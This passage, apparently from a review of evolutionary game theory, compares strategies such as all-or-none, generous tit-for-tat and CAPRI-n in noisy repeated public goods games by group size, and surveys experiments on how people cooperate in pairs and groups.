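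xⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

For a pair, this is the critical share c/(b − c) from the donation game. The table sets c = 1.

| Group size n | r when r/n = 0.85 | Gain from one defection | Critical share | Gain from one defection when r = 2.4 | Critical share when r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.15 | 31% | 0.20 | 38% |
| 5 | 4.25 | 0.15 | 46% | 0.52 | 78% |
| 7 | 5.95 | 0.15 | 56% | 0.66 | 88% |
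| 10 | 8.50 | 0.15 | 65% | 0.76 | 93% |

In groups of three, the two assumptions lead to similar results. In groups of ten, all-or-none players need a small majority under one assumption and must make up nearly the whole population under the other. The critical share rises with group size even when r/n is fixed, because a single defector prevents full cooperation and a larger group is more likely to contain one. At the critical share of 65%, only one all-or-none player in fifty belongs to a group of ten without defectors, but full cooperation is so profitable that the rule still breaks even.

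By the stability condition for groups that make mistakes, the all-or-none rule needs an r of about 2.35 in a group of ten with a 5% error rate, so it would be barely stable at 2.4. The groups of ten in the 2014 study had an r of 8.5, more than three times that minimum.

Still, a high r does not fully explain the rule's success. Pinheiro and colleagues also ran their model without errors for groups of five at r = 2, 3 and 4, and cooperation remained high at all three values as long as games lasted many rounds. At r = 2, a contributor gets back only 0.4 of each contribution, less than in the 2015 simulations for groups of the same size.

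### Which assumption fits which goods

Keeping r/n fixed makes sense for goods that people can enjoy without leaving less for others. A flood warning is as useful to each household in a village of a hundred as in a village of ten, so the total benefit grows with the number of households. Keeping r fixed makes sense for goods that people divide among themselves, such as a harvest or a sum of money. If one boat leaves a tonne of fish in the sea, the other boats have a tonne to share, however many of them there are.

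Hilbe and colleagues attribute the rule's success in the 2014 study to fixing r/n, which makes r grow in proportion to group size. They argue that this advantage for large groups is unrealistic in many cases, including the management of common resources. This seems right for fisheries and shared wells, although many real goods fall between a fixed r and a fixed r/n. A repaired pump may serve twenty households as well as ten but not two hundred, so r would rise with group size at first and then level off.

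Goods that everyone can enjoy at once pose a further difficulty. In the public goods game, the tenth contribution adds as much as the first. By contrast, one lighthouse protects every ship that passes, and nine more on the same rock would add almost nothing. For r/n to stay constant as a group grows, each additional member's contribution must be useful to everyone without duplicating what others have provided. Contributions to a shared collection of different software tools might meet this condition.

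### Which strategies compete

The two studies also differed in the strategies they allowed. In the 2014 model, players who use the same rule always intend the same move, because they all respond to the same total. This helps all-or-none players recover from mistakes, but it is true of every other rule in the model too. The model excludes tit-for-tat, because players who copy others must distinguish the others' moves from their own. It also excludes rules that forgive with a certain probability. In the two-player simulations, tit-for-tat helped Pavlov displace defectors, and generous tit-for-tat was a serious rival at low values of b/c, so their absence could have helped or hurt the all-or-none rule.

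In *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined the 2014 study's r/n of 0.85 with the full set of memory-one rules and an error rate of 1%. In groups of two, five and ten, players tended to contribute if most of the group had contributed or most had defected, and to defect if the numbers were more even. This resembles the all-or-none rule, with some tolerance for exceptions. However, the average strategy was numerically closer to a generous rule than to all-or-none, especially in large groups.

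That comparison puts the all-or-none rule at a disadvantage because its probabilities are all zero or one, while an average over many strategies will usually have intermediate probabilities. Under the generous rules in the comparison, the probability of contributing changes in equal steps as the number of contributors rises. These rules therefore cannot make players likely to contribute at both extremes and unlikely to do so in between, as they were in these simulations. The evolved behaviour was closer to generosity by one measure, but its pattern was more like Pavlov's.

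In their 2017 study of longer memory, Hilbe and colleagues also simulated the public goods game with memory-one strategies. Players could choose from a larger set of rules than in the 2014 study, and all-or-none strategies still predominated. The rule's success therefore does not depend on limiting players to deterministic responses to the total number of contributors.

Chen and colleagues also found that holding r/n constant does not remove the disadvantage of large groups. Raising r/n increased cooperation in groups of every size, but much less steeply in large ones, so r would have to rise faster than n to keep cooperation at the same level as a group grows. Larger groups could do better only when r was low relative to n. This makes sense because the same ratio means a larger r in a larger group. At r/n = 0.6, for example, a pair has an r of 1.2, which is too low for Pavlov to be stable,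 while a group of ten has an r of 6.

The way mutants arise may account for some of the decline in large groups. A mutant with randomly drawn probabilities almost never follows a rule exactly. If it contributes after full cooperation with probability 0.95 instead of 1, this has the same effect as a 5% error rate in those rounds. In a group of seven such players, at least one would defect after about 30% of fully cooperative rounds, compared with about 10% in a pair. The 2014 study used deterministic rules, so its players deviated from them only through the errors built into the model.

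Random mutants also very rarely come close to the all-or-none rule, especially in larger groups. The chance that all 2n probabilities fall within 0.1 of the rule's values is one in 10,000 for a pair but one in ten billion for a group of five. A simulation with ten million mutants would produce about a thousand such strategies for pairs and almost certainly none for groups of five. Not every probability has to be this accurate, because some situations seldom arise, but a precise cooperative rule is still much less likely to appear in large groups. The results might differ if strategies evolved by small changes to existing ones, or if mutation favoured probabilities near 0 and 1.

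### Tolerance when errors are common

The all-or-none rule treats one defector in a group as seriously as several. Pinheiro and colleagues tested whether this strictness persists as errors become more frequent, using groups of five with r/n at 0.85. At error rates between 1% and 10%, players evolved to defect after mixed rounds, most consistently when there was only one contributor or one defector. Above 10%, the range of totals that led to defection narrowed, and players increasingly treated nearly unanimous rounds as unanimous. They still contributed after full cooperation or full defection at error rates of up to 20%.

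This is because unanimity stops being a reliable sign of what players intended. If all five intend the same move, their moves agree 77% of the time at an error rate of 5%, 59% at 10% and only 33% at 20%. At 20%, exactly one player slips in 41% of rounds, so players who tolerate one exception would recognize their common intention in about 74% of rounds instead of 33%.

Tolerance lets one member defect deliberately without provoking a response. With r/n at 0.85, that member gains only 0.15c per round, so the temptation is weak. In a group of five with r = 2.4, the gain would be 0.52c. The tolerance that evolved in the 2014 model may therefore be exploitable when r stays fixed as groups grow.

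### Memory and group size

In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) examined what share of all strategies can maintain cooperation, without singling out any one rule. They considered strategies that lead to full cooperation when everyone uses them, and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen one would resist invasion by every strategy that does not. They did the same for strategies that lead to full defection. Populations in their model keep moving between cooperation and defection, and the balance between the two probabilities determines how much time they spend in each.

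Larger groups had relatively fewer robust cooperative strategies and relatively more robust defecting ones. The researchers checked this by drawing a million strategies of each kind and testing them against 100,000 random mutants. They kept the total benefit of a contribution constant, which is equivalent to fixing r, so the temptation to defect rose with group size, as in the 2015 simulations.

Longer memory had the opposite effect in pairs. It lets players respond more effectively to rare departures from the usual behaviour, which matters more for cooperators than for defectors. Cooperators can punish a defector by withdrawing their cooperation, which is valuable, but defectors can do little to punish a lone cooperator except keep defecting.

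Stewart and Plotkin also let memory length evolve, starting from one round, with r = 1.2. In pairs, memory grew, cooperators came to outnumber defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. In groups of ten, after 50,000 generations, players remembered only about two rounds and defectors still outnumbered cooperators.

The all-or-none rule gives some idea of why. At r = 1.2 and without errors, it is stable in a pair if k is at least 2, but in a group of ten only if k is at least 5. This is only a rough guide, because the strategies in this model depended on how often players had contributed but not on in which rounds, so they could not implement the rule exactly for k above 1.

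The comparison between pairs and groups of ten also exaggerates the effect of group size, because the entire population had only ten members. A lone unconditional defector earns more than the all-or-none players in the same group, so defection spreads if that group is the whole population. In a large population, most all-or-none players would belong to groups without defectors and, if r is high enough, would earn more than the defector. Stewart and Plotkin themselves show that robust cooperative strategies exist for any group size if the population is large enough.

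Longer memory creates another problem if players don't all remember the same number of rounds. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of all-or-none players with different values of k failed to sustain mutual cooperation, and for some combinations the cooperation rate was close to zero. The researchers proposed a rule that keeps a running count of rounds in which the players' moves matched and cooperates when the count reaches a threshold. Players with different thresholds could still cooperate often, but the rule was tested only in pairs.

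The same problem would arise in groups. Suppose four members of a group of five use the all-or-none rule with k = 1, and the fifth uses k = 2. After a mistake, all five defect. The four then contribute again, but the fifth defects for one more round, so the round is mixed and everyone defects again. The group alternates between four contributors and none, just as it would with an unconditional defector. It returns to full cooperation only if the fifth member contributes by mistake in a round when the other four contribute. In a very long game with rare errors, this group would cooperate fully only about one-eleventh of the time.

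This could prevent a population from moving to a longer punishment even if it would benefit from one. With r = 3, the first player to use k = 2 would average about 1.3 in such a group, while players in groups that all use k = 1 would average nearly 2. A larger group is also more likely to include someone with a different k, so the all-or-none rule requires players to agree on the length of punishment as well as on the rule.

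### Why unrestricted tests stop at small groups

To calculate payoffs for arbitrary memory-one strategies, researchers usually treat every combination of the players' moves as a separate state. With n players there are 2ⁿ states, and the calculation needs the probability of moving from each state to every other. For five players, these probabilities fill a 32 by 32 table. For 20 players, the table has more than a million rows and as many columns. A simulation must repeat the calculation for millions of mutants and for different mixtures of mutants and residents in a group. In 2015, Hilbe and colleagues put the practical limit at between five and ten players.

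Chen and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of states. When mutations are rare, a population contains at most two strategies at a time. Calculating a player's payoff then requires only that player's own move and the number of contributors among the other players using each strategy. Combinations of moves that match in these respects can share a single state.

| Group size n | States in the usual method | Largest number of states in the new method |
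|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 18 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 220 |

The new method gives exactly the same payoffs as the old one. For groups of ten, it reduced the computing time for a simulation from at least two weeks to seven hours.

Even with this method, frequent mutation takes a lot of computation to study, because the number of states grows roughly as nᵐ when m strategies are present at once. This is a serious limitation because frequent mutation greatly increased cooperation in some two-player simulations. Longer memory is also difficult to study, since a group of ten that remembers every move from two rounds has as many possible histories as a group of 20 that remembers one. Faster payoff calculations also do not make random mutation more likely to produce a precise rule.

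The alternative is to study larger groups with only a few strategies. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated groups of three to 16 players with four strategies: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, conditional cooperation and a "hump-shaped" strategy. Players using the hump-shaped strategy contribute more as others' contributions rise to about half of the maximum, then less as those contributions rise further.

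Cooperation generally declined as groups grew, even though full cooperation was worth more to each member of a larger group. In one set of simulations, the benefit of contributions rose steeply around the halfway point. Conditional cooperators made up about 96% of the population in groups of four. In groups of 12, hump-shaped players were the most common and coexisted with unconditional cooperators, and the cooperation rate was about 56%. In groups of 16, defectors were the most common and the rate fell to about 5%.

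When Otsubo and colleagues removed the hump-shaped strategy, defectors prevailed in groups of nine or more, so a model without it would have underestimated how large a cooperative group can be. Although this strategy exploits others, it made cooperation possible in larger groups because it could coexist with unconditional cooperators and help them keep defectors out.

The all-or-none rule was not among the four strategies. It is almost the reverse of the hump-shaped one, since its users contribute after rounds in which everyone or no one contributed, and defect otherwise. Its main strength is quick recovery from mistakes, which gives no advantage in this model because each group settles into a steady level of contributions before selection acts.

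## Rival rules for noisy groups

In a group, the all-or-none rule has two main weaknesses. Every mistake stops all contributions for a round, and one persistent defector stops them every other round. Researchers have proposed other rules that reduce one weakness or the other. This section compares them on four points: how much a rule's users cooperate with each other when they make mistakes, what they lose to a member who always defects, whether unconditional cooperators can spread among them, and how much they have to remember. The example is again a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1, in which full cooperation earns each member 2 per round.

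### Cooperating if enough others did

The simplest rivals are threshold rules, under which a player contributes if at least M of the other n − 1 members contributed in the last round. A player with M = 0 always contributes, while a player with M = n − 1 contributes only if all the others did. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed these rules in 1988, and *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) adds mistakes to their model.

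Without mistakes, only the strictest rule can keep defectors out. In the group of five, players with M = 4 stop contributing for good after a single defection, so a defector earns 2.4 once and nothing afterwards. Contributing earns more on average if the chance of another round is above one in six. With M = 3, each of four contributors still sees three others contributing, so a lone defector can earn 2.4 in every round. But the strictest rule is vulnerable to the same drift as tit-for-tat, because more tolerant players earn just as much until someone defects.

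Choi and Huhh show that mistakes can prevent this drift. In their model, cooperators sometimes fail to contribute, but nobody contributes by accident. After a mistake, strict players all stop, while a more tolerant player among them may contribute alone for another round. In the example, the tolerant player loses 0.4 by doing so, which makes tolerance a disadvantage. The strictest rule then becomes evolutionarily stable if mistakes are rare and the game is long.

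Mistakes can also protect tolerant players from defectors, because accidental defections use up the group's tolerance. With M = 3 and a 1% error rate, cooperation among five players breaks down only when at least two of them defect by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 1,000 rounds. If one of the five always defects, a single mistake by anyone else is enough, and cooperation lasts only about 25 rounds. In a game with no fixed end, the defector collects about 60 in total, compared with about 2,000 from contributing. Contributing is better only if the game is likely to last long enough. If the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, contributing still earns more (19.6 against 17.5), but if the chance is one in five, defecting earns slightly more.

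These results concern stability, not how much players cooperate. With a 1% error rate, five players using the strictest rule cooperate for about 20 rounds on average before a mistake ends cooperation permanently, and a group of 100 cooperates for fewer than two. If players can also contribute by accident, five strict players resume cooperating only when all of them do so in the same round, which happens on average once in ten billion rounds. All-or-none players resume cooperating after a single round in which everyone defects.

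A lower threshold solves this problem. With M = 2, a group of five returns to full cooperation after any round with at least two contributors, so its members cooperate 99% of the time at a 1% error rate. But a persistent defector can then exploit the others for about 3,000 rounds before mistakes end the group's cooperation. A cleverer defector would contribute after such a breakdown until someone else's mistake restarted cooperation, about 25 rounds later, and then defect again. This would earn the defector an average of nearly 2.4, compared with 2 from full cooperation. Mistakes therefore protect tolerant rules from defectors much less reliably when they can restore cooperation as well as end it.

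### Matching the rest of the group

A threshold makes players switch abruptly from full cooperation to none. In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa reports that Boyd and Richerson's pessimistic conclusion about large groups changes significantly if players instead adjust their contributions gradually to the average of the others'.

Under proportional tit-for-tat, a player contributes with probability j/(n − 1) if j of the other n − 1 members contributed in the last round. With two players, this is ordinary tit-for-tat. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues suggest in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) that the proportional rule may be a more natural extension of tit-for-tat to groups than the threshold rules.

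In a long game, a player using this rule always earns the average payoff of the rest of the group. The player's chance of contributing equals the share of the others who contributed in the previous round, so in the long run the player contributes exactly as often as the others do on average. Because everyone receives the same share of the pot, equal contributions mean equal payoffs. This holds whatever strategies the others use, although some of them may earn more than the average and others less.

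Generous rules of the same family enforce a different relation:

others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s)(r − 1)c.

The last part contains (r − 1)c, the payoff from full cooperation, and the slope s lies between 0 and 1. If a generous player with s = 0.8 earns 1 less than under full cooperation, the others earn on average 0.8 less. The generous player therefore never earns more than the group's average. At s = 1, the rule becomes proportional tit-for-tat.

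The table gives each rule's probability of contributing in the group of five, using Hilbe and colleagues' formulas.

| Contributors among the other four | Proportional tit-for-tat | Generous (s = 0.8), after contributing | Generous (s = 0.8), after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

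Proportional tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of five players using it defects by mistake, each of the other four defects in the next round with probability one-quarter, so on average there is again one defection. The number of defectors then drifts up or down at random until everyone contributes or everyone defects. A single mistake leads to full defection one time in five. Over a very long game, the players contribute only half the time, however rare mistakes are, just like two tit-for-tat players.

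Generosity makes defections die out. One mistake leads on average to 1/((1 − s)(r − 1)) defections, counting the mistake itself. In the example this is 2.5, compared with six under the all-or-none rule. At a 1% error rate, the players cooperate about 98% of the time instead of 94%. The formula does not depend on the group size n, so the same generous rule would repair mistakes with just as few defections in a larger group.

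The same rule is not safe in a larger group. Suppose one member always defects and the other n − 1 use a generous rule. Hilbe and colleagues' result for groups of allies implies that the defector's loss, relative to full cooperation, is s(n − 1) − (n − 2) times the loss of each generous player. For s = 0.8, this factor is 0.2 in a group of five. The generous players each earn about 1.06, which is 0.94 less than under full cooperation. The defector earns 1.81, so defecting still lowers its payoff, but only by 0.19.

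In a group of six the factor is zero, and the defector earns exactly as much as under full cooperation. In a group of eight it is −0.4, so the defector gains from the others' losses and earns 2.24. In general, defectors can invade a generous population once

n > (2 − s)/(1 − s),

which gives 6 for s = 0.8. The reason is that each player's response to one defector weakens as the group grows, because the defector makes up a smaller share of the others, but the degree of forgiveness stays the same. In simulations with r = 2, Hilbe and colleagues found that generous players were the most common type only in groups of fewer than six.

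A larger group can stay safe by being less generous, with 1 − s below 1/(n − 1), but then each mistake leads to more than (n − 1)/(r − 1) defections. In a group of 100 with r = 3, that minimum is about 50, compared with 101 defections under the all-or-none rule. At r = 2 the figures are 99 and 101, so the advantage almost disappears. Whichever rule a large group uses, the threat that deters deliberate defection also makes accidental defection damaging.

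As in pairs, generous players can't keep out unconditional cooperators, whatever the group's size. At a 1% error rate, an unconditional cooperator in the group of five earns slightly more than generous players do among themselves.

Hilbe and colleagues also studied a player who keeps to one rule while the others gradually adapt theirs. Proportional tit-for-tat was the most successful rule for this player. Conditional cooperation encouraged the others to cooperate in small groups, but in groups of eight, their strategies hardly depended on whether this player was a conditional cooperator or a defector.

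### Making sure that nobody comes out ahead

In *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018), the physicists Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek looked for a rule that would sustain cooperation without letting any other player do better than its user. They set three requirements for such a rule.

- Efficiency: if everyone uses the rule, the share of rounds with full cooperation approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer.
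- Defensibility: when mistakes are negligible, no other player earns more than the user in the long run, whatever strategies the others use and even if they conspire.
- Distinguishability: a user whose partners all cooperate unconditionally earns more than they do.

The first two requirements are enough to make the rule an equilibrium for any r between 1 and n. If one player abandons it, defensibility ensures that this player earns no more than any of the others, and so no more than the group's average. That average is highest under full cooperation, when each player earns (r − 1)c, so the player would have earned at least as much by keeping to the rule. The players therefore don't need to know r, whereas the all-or-none rule is stable only if r is high enough.

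Pavlov fails the second requirement, because an unconditional defector earns more than its users do: 1.2 against 0.7 in the group of five.

How serious this failure is depends on what players care about. The defector would have earned 2 by cooperating, so a player who wants a high payoff has no reason to defect. Li and Hao (2018) prove a stronger version of this point in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*. If r is above both n/2 and 2n/(n + 1), a single all-or-none player prevents any other member from earning more than the payoff from full cooperation, whatever the others do. Members who collude can't raise their average above that payoff either.

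The example meets this condition, since r is 3 and n/2 is 2.5. The limit is n/2 because one player has little power over a large group. If one member defects and n − 2 others always contribute, the defector earns at least r(n − 2)/n, even if the remaining player never contributes. When r is n/2 or lower, that is at least as much as each player earns under full cooperation. Defensibility is a different kind of protection, and it matters most to players who compete with the rest of their group, as in very small populations.

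### Why protection needs a long memory

Murase and Baek already knew of a two-player rule, based on tit-for-tat, that met all three requirements. It fails with three players because they misread each other's punishments. If one player defects by mistake, the other two defect in response. The first player tries to make amends, but the other two have now seen each other defect, so they keep defecting to protect themselves.

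Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search the rules for three players that depend on the previous two rounds. Treating the other two players as interchangeable left 2⁴⁰ rules, or about 1.1 trillion. About 3.5 million were defensible, but none of these was also efficient. The best of them reached full cooperation in only about one-eighth of rounds.

They then extended 256 of these rules to three rounds of memory, changing some responses so that the group could recover from any two mistakes. All 256 extended rules met the three requirements. Under these rules, a player keeps cooperating after everyone has cooperated, but a player whose defection provoked no response defects again. If the others retaliate, the player accepts it, and those who retaliated then forgive. When two members happen to cooperate in a defecting group, they keep cooperating, and the third joins them after two rounds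 of defecting alone. Players also check the third round back for signs that the group is recovering from a mistake, and cooperate if it is.

Murase and Baek also proved that, in any group of n players with n at least three, a rule needs at least n rounds of memory to be both efficient and defensible. A defensible player cannot go back to contributing while even one other member keeps defecting, so a group in full defection can escape only if at least n − 1 members contribute by mistake. For cooperation to prevail in the long run, it must be harder to break than defection, which means it must survive any n − 1 mistakes.

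Suppose a player remembers only n − 1 rounds. The others can defect first and wait until this player defects too. They then make the same moves they would make if the player had started the defection through a series of mistakes. By the time cooperation returns, the player has borne the loss and forgotten who defected first. The others can repeat this as often as they like. With one more round of memory, the player would see that the group was already defecting before the supposed mistakes.

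### Five rules for a group of any size

In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) constructed a rule by reasoning, because a computer search was not feasible for larger groups. They named it CAPRI-n after the initials of its five parts. Players look back 2n − 1 rounds and compare how often each member has defected.

- Cooperate: contribute if everyone contributed in the last round.
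- Accept: if full cooperation is further back but still within memory, contribute if nobody has defected more often than you since then.
- Punish: defect if someone has defected more often than you since then.
- Recover: if nobody remembers full cooperation, contribute after a round in which all members but one contributed.
- In all other cases, defect.

The first three parts apply only if the highest and lowest numbers of defections by any member over the remembered rounds differ by less than n. Murase and Baek trace how three players repair a single mistake, and the group of five repairs one the same way.

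| Round | Moves | Payoff of the member who slipped | Payoff of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CCCCC | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (accident) | DCCCC | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | CDDDD | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | CCCCC | 2 | 2 |

At the start of round 3, only the member who slipped has defected, so that member accepts punishment by contributing while the others defect. Everyone has then defected once, so they all contribute in round 4. The group recovers as quickly as under the all-or-none rule, with five defections instead of six. The outcome is also fairer, since each member loses 2 over the two disrupted rounds, whereas under the all-or-none rule the member who slipped loses least.

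A persistent defector gains only once, because the others keep punishing until they no longer remember full cooperation and then defect indefinitely. Unconditional cooperators do slightly worse than CAPRI players because, when someone else defects by mistake, they contribute during the round of punishment and lose 0.4. But CAPRI players systematically exploit a group of unconditional cooperators only after they have defected by mistake n times in a row. With five players and a 1% error rate, the chance of this in any particular run of five rounds is one in ten billion.

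CAPRI's main weakness is that several mistakes close together can push the group into full defection, which it can normally escape only when n − 1 members contribute by mistake in the same round. The probability of this in any round is about nεⁿ⁻¹. At a 1% error rate, escape takes about 3,300 rounds on average in a group of three and 20 million in a group of five. Misperception can also lead to full defection, because players who disagree about past moves may have to pass through it before their records match again.

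Murase and Baek calculated that, with an error rate of 0.01%, CAPRI players all cooperate 99.9% of the time in pairs, 99.7% in groups of three and 97.8% in groups of four. At the same error rate, all-or-none players would all cooperate in more than 99.9% of rounds at each of these sizes. CAPRI approaches full cooperation as the error rate approaches zero, but larger groups need lower error rates for it to work well. Murase and Baek acknowledge that errors may limit the number of players and that larger groups may need modified rules.

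When mistakes are this rare, CAPRI competes well. In simulated groups of three, it was far more common than any of the 64 deterministic memory-one rules over a wide range of benefits and population sizes. None of five million random mutants with the same memory length had a better chance of taking over a CAPRI population than a mutant with no advantage. In pairs, Pavlov remained a serious rival when benefits were high or the population was large, even though it earns less than CAPRI when the two meet. A third strategy, (1, 1, 1, 0), could spread among CAPRI players by drift, and Pavlov could then replace it.

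### Simplicity, repair and protection

The table compares the rules in the group of five with r = 3 and c = 1. The payoffs with a defector are long-run averages when players make no mistakes.

| Rule | Cooperation among users, ε = 0.01 | Payoff of one persistent defector | Payoff of each other member | Unconditional cooperators among users | Rounds remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none | 94% | 1.2 | 0.7 | earn much less | 1 |
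| Threshold, M = 4 | 1% | 0 | 0 | earn less | 1 |
| Threshold, M = 2 | 99% | 2.4 | 1.4 | earn almost the same | 1 |
| Proportional tit-for-tat | 50% | 0 | 0 | earn more | 1 |
| Generous, s = 0.8 | 98% | 1.8 | 1.1 | earn slightly more | 1 |
| CAPRI-5 | high only if mistakes are much rarer | 0 | 0 | earn slightly less | 9 |

The rules with one round of memory either recover well from mistakes or leave a persistent defector with nothing, but none does both. Murase and Baek's proof explains this by showing that, in a group of five, any rule that is both efficient and fully protective needs at least five rounds of memory. CAPRI-5 uses nine, and its users have to count every member's defections, while all-or-none players only need to know whether the last round was unanimous.

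Among the simple rules, the choice is mainly between all-or-none and generosity. Generous players lose less to mistakes and to a lone defector, so they do better in a small group whose members and strategies are fixed. If strategies can spread, all-or-none has the advantage of keeping out unconditional cooperators, who would eventually let defectors in. A group that expects a persistent defector has reason to prefer CAPRI if its members keep good records and almost never make mistakes.

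## Experiments with people in pairs and groups

Of the familiar rules for two players, only Pavlov cooperates after mutual defection but keeps defecting against a partner who doesn't retaliate, so experimenters can look for this combination in people's choices. Early studies reported it in most players, but later studies with far more data found very little of it. Few group experiments were designed to test the all-or-none rule, but some recorded enough data to check its main predictions.

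### Early evidence for Pavlov

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had students play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in two versions, with players either moving simultaneously or taking turns. According to the book *Frozen Evolution*, the players were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern, who played for money and did not know the theory. Wedekind and Milinski reported in *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996) that cooperation dominated in both versions. They classified 70% of the players as Pavlovian and 30% as similar to generous tit-for-tat, and players kept to the same kind of strategy in both versions.

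Earnings broadly followed the theory. Pavlovian players seemed to do better in simultaneous play and generous ones in alternating play, where two Pavlov players get out of step after a mistake. But the Pavlovian players lost less to defectors than the theory predicted. This suggests that they did not always cooperate after mutual defection, so they were probably closer to the softened rule (1, 0, 0, x) than to Pavlov. According to Frozen Evolution, players also used information from several earlier rounds, which would help them recognize a persistent defector.

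In 1998, Milinski and Wedekind tested whether memory limits the strategies that people use. After each choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players had to search for matching pairs among 32 cards. This task shifted players towards generous tit-for-tat, which makes sense because they need to remember only their partner's last move to use it, while Pavlov also requires them to remember their own.

*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) later found that having to keep replacing old information in memory with new impaired people's use of strategy, while holding other information in mind did not. Any rule that responds to the last round needs this kind of updating, so the result does not show that Pavlov is especially demanding.

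### What larger data sets show

*Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2021) reanalysed 12 experiments with more than 1,900 people and almost 145,000 decisions. The table shows how often people cooperated in the second half of a session, when they had some experience, and what three deterministic rules prescribe.

| Last round (own move first) | Pavlov | Tit-for-tat | Grim | People |
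|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| CD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| DC | 0% | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| DD | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The last row is the main evidence against Pavlov. People cooperated much more than 10% of the time after mutual defection in only one of the 12 experiments, and in that one they cooperated only about a third of the time.

Averages can mislead here because people who always defect spend more rounds in mutual defection than others do, so they count heavily in the last row. Backhaus and Breitmoser therefore also estimated strategies separately for different types of player. They found one type that nearly always defected and two cooperative types that differed mainly in how likely they were to cooperate in the first round. Both cooperative types almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation and defected after mutual defection. After only one player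 had defected, they sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. These strategies hardly varied with the payoffs or the chance of another round, so Pavlov's instability in some of the games is unlikely to be the only reason it was rare.

Such players are poor at repairing mistakes. If two people both follow the average probabilities in the table and one of them defects, they have only a 23% chance of returning to mutual cooperation before they fall into mutual defection. Once there, they stay for about 13 rounds on average.

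Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed the same experiments in 2018 and, according to Backhaus and Breitmoser, concluded that unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and Grim account for most of the data. In a 2019 study, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to specify their strategies directly, instead of inferring them from moves, and again found little use of Pavlov.

Pavlov should be most useful when players make mistakes, but none of these experiments tested that. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber did, by switching some moves to the opposite of what the player had chosen. They found that people tended to be lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate against a first defection, and forgiving, meaning that they returned to cooperation after punishing. Pavlov is forgiving but not lenient. Lenience is sensible when errors are common, since a single defection by a cooperative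 partner is probably an accident. If the other player overlooks the accident, it is the only defection, whereas two Pavlov players would defect three times in total, including the accident, before cooperating again.

People were often lenient even in the part of the experiment without induced errors. In 42% of cases, players who had cooperated in every round did not immediately retaliate when their partner defected (Grujić, 2012, *Models of social behaviour based on game theory*).

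### How the same choices can get different labels

Tit-for-tat, Grim and Pavlov players all keep cooperating while both players cooperate, and all defect after a partner's first defection. Experimenters can tell these rules apart only by what a player does after defecting, so two people who cooperate throughout a game provide no evidence about which rule either is using.

The result also depends on which strategies the researcher compares. For example, a player might cooperate with probabilities 0.95, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 after CC, CD, DC and DD. If the researcher compares only Pavlov and tit-for-tat, this player is much closer to Pavlov, because the player and Pavlov both exploit a partner who cooperates. If Grim is also an option, it fits better than Pavlov, because the player usually defects after mutual defection. Players who exploit cooperators but lose little to defectors, like Wedekind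 and Milinski's Pavlovians, could therefore be classified as Pavlov players in one study and Grim players in another.

Researchers must also choose whether to treat irregular behaviour as error or as part of the strategy. If they allow only deterministic rules, they have to classify someone who cooperates a third of the time after being exploited as, for example, a Grim player who makes many mistakes. Backhaus and Breitmoser argue that cooperative players do vary their response, and that a probabilistic model fits better than even a generous selection of deterministic rules.

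Part of their evidence concerns players who had at least five rounds in which they cooperated and their partner defected. All three rules in the table require defection in the next round, but only about a quarter to a third of these players made choices that differed significantly from coin tosses. This test is weak for players with few such rounds. A player with five had to make the same choice after every one to count as different from random, and someone who intends to defect but slips 20% of the time has only about a one in three chance of doing that. The comparison of whole models is therefore better evidence than this count.

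Memory raises a similar problem. A player who overlooks one defection but retaliates after two in a row is following a fixed rule, but an analysis based only on the last round would show the player cooperating about half the time after a partner's defection. Fudenberg and colleagues argued that some people do remember two rounds, but Backhaus and Breitmoser found that adding a second round of memory improved the fit too little to justify the extra complexity.

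These differences help reconcile the early and late results. Wedekind and Milinski's experiment is good evidence that many people consider their own last move and will exploit a cooperative partner, but weaker evidence that people reliably cooperate after mutual defection. The later data count strongly against that part of the rule, at least in the fairly short games that most economists have studied.

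### Three is a crowd

Jelena Grujić and colleagues compared pairs directly with larger groups in *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas* (2012). Their 228 volunteers, recruited in Madrid, played 100 rounds in fixed groups of two, three, four or five. In each round, a player made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to everyone else in the group. For each other member who cooperated, the player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. The player earned nothing from members who defected. Players did not know the number of rounds, though they knew roughly how long the session would last.

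At least about 60% of the players cooperated in the first round, whatever the size of their group. In pairs, cooperation then fell for about 20 rounds before rising above 80%. In groups of three, four and five, it declined and did not recover. Grujić suggests that nobody had previously seen the rise in pairs because earlier experiments were much shorter.

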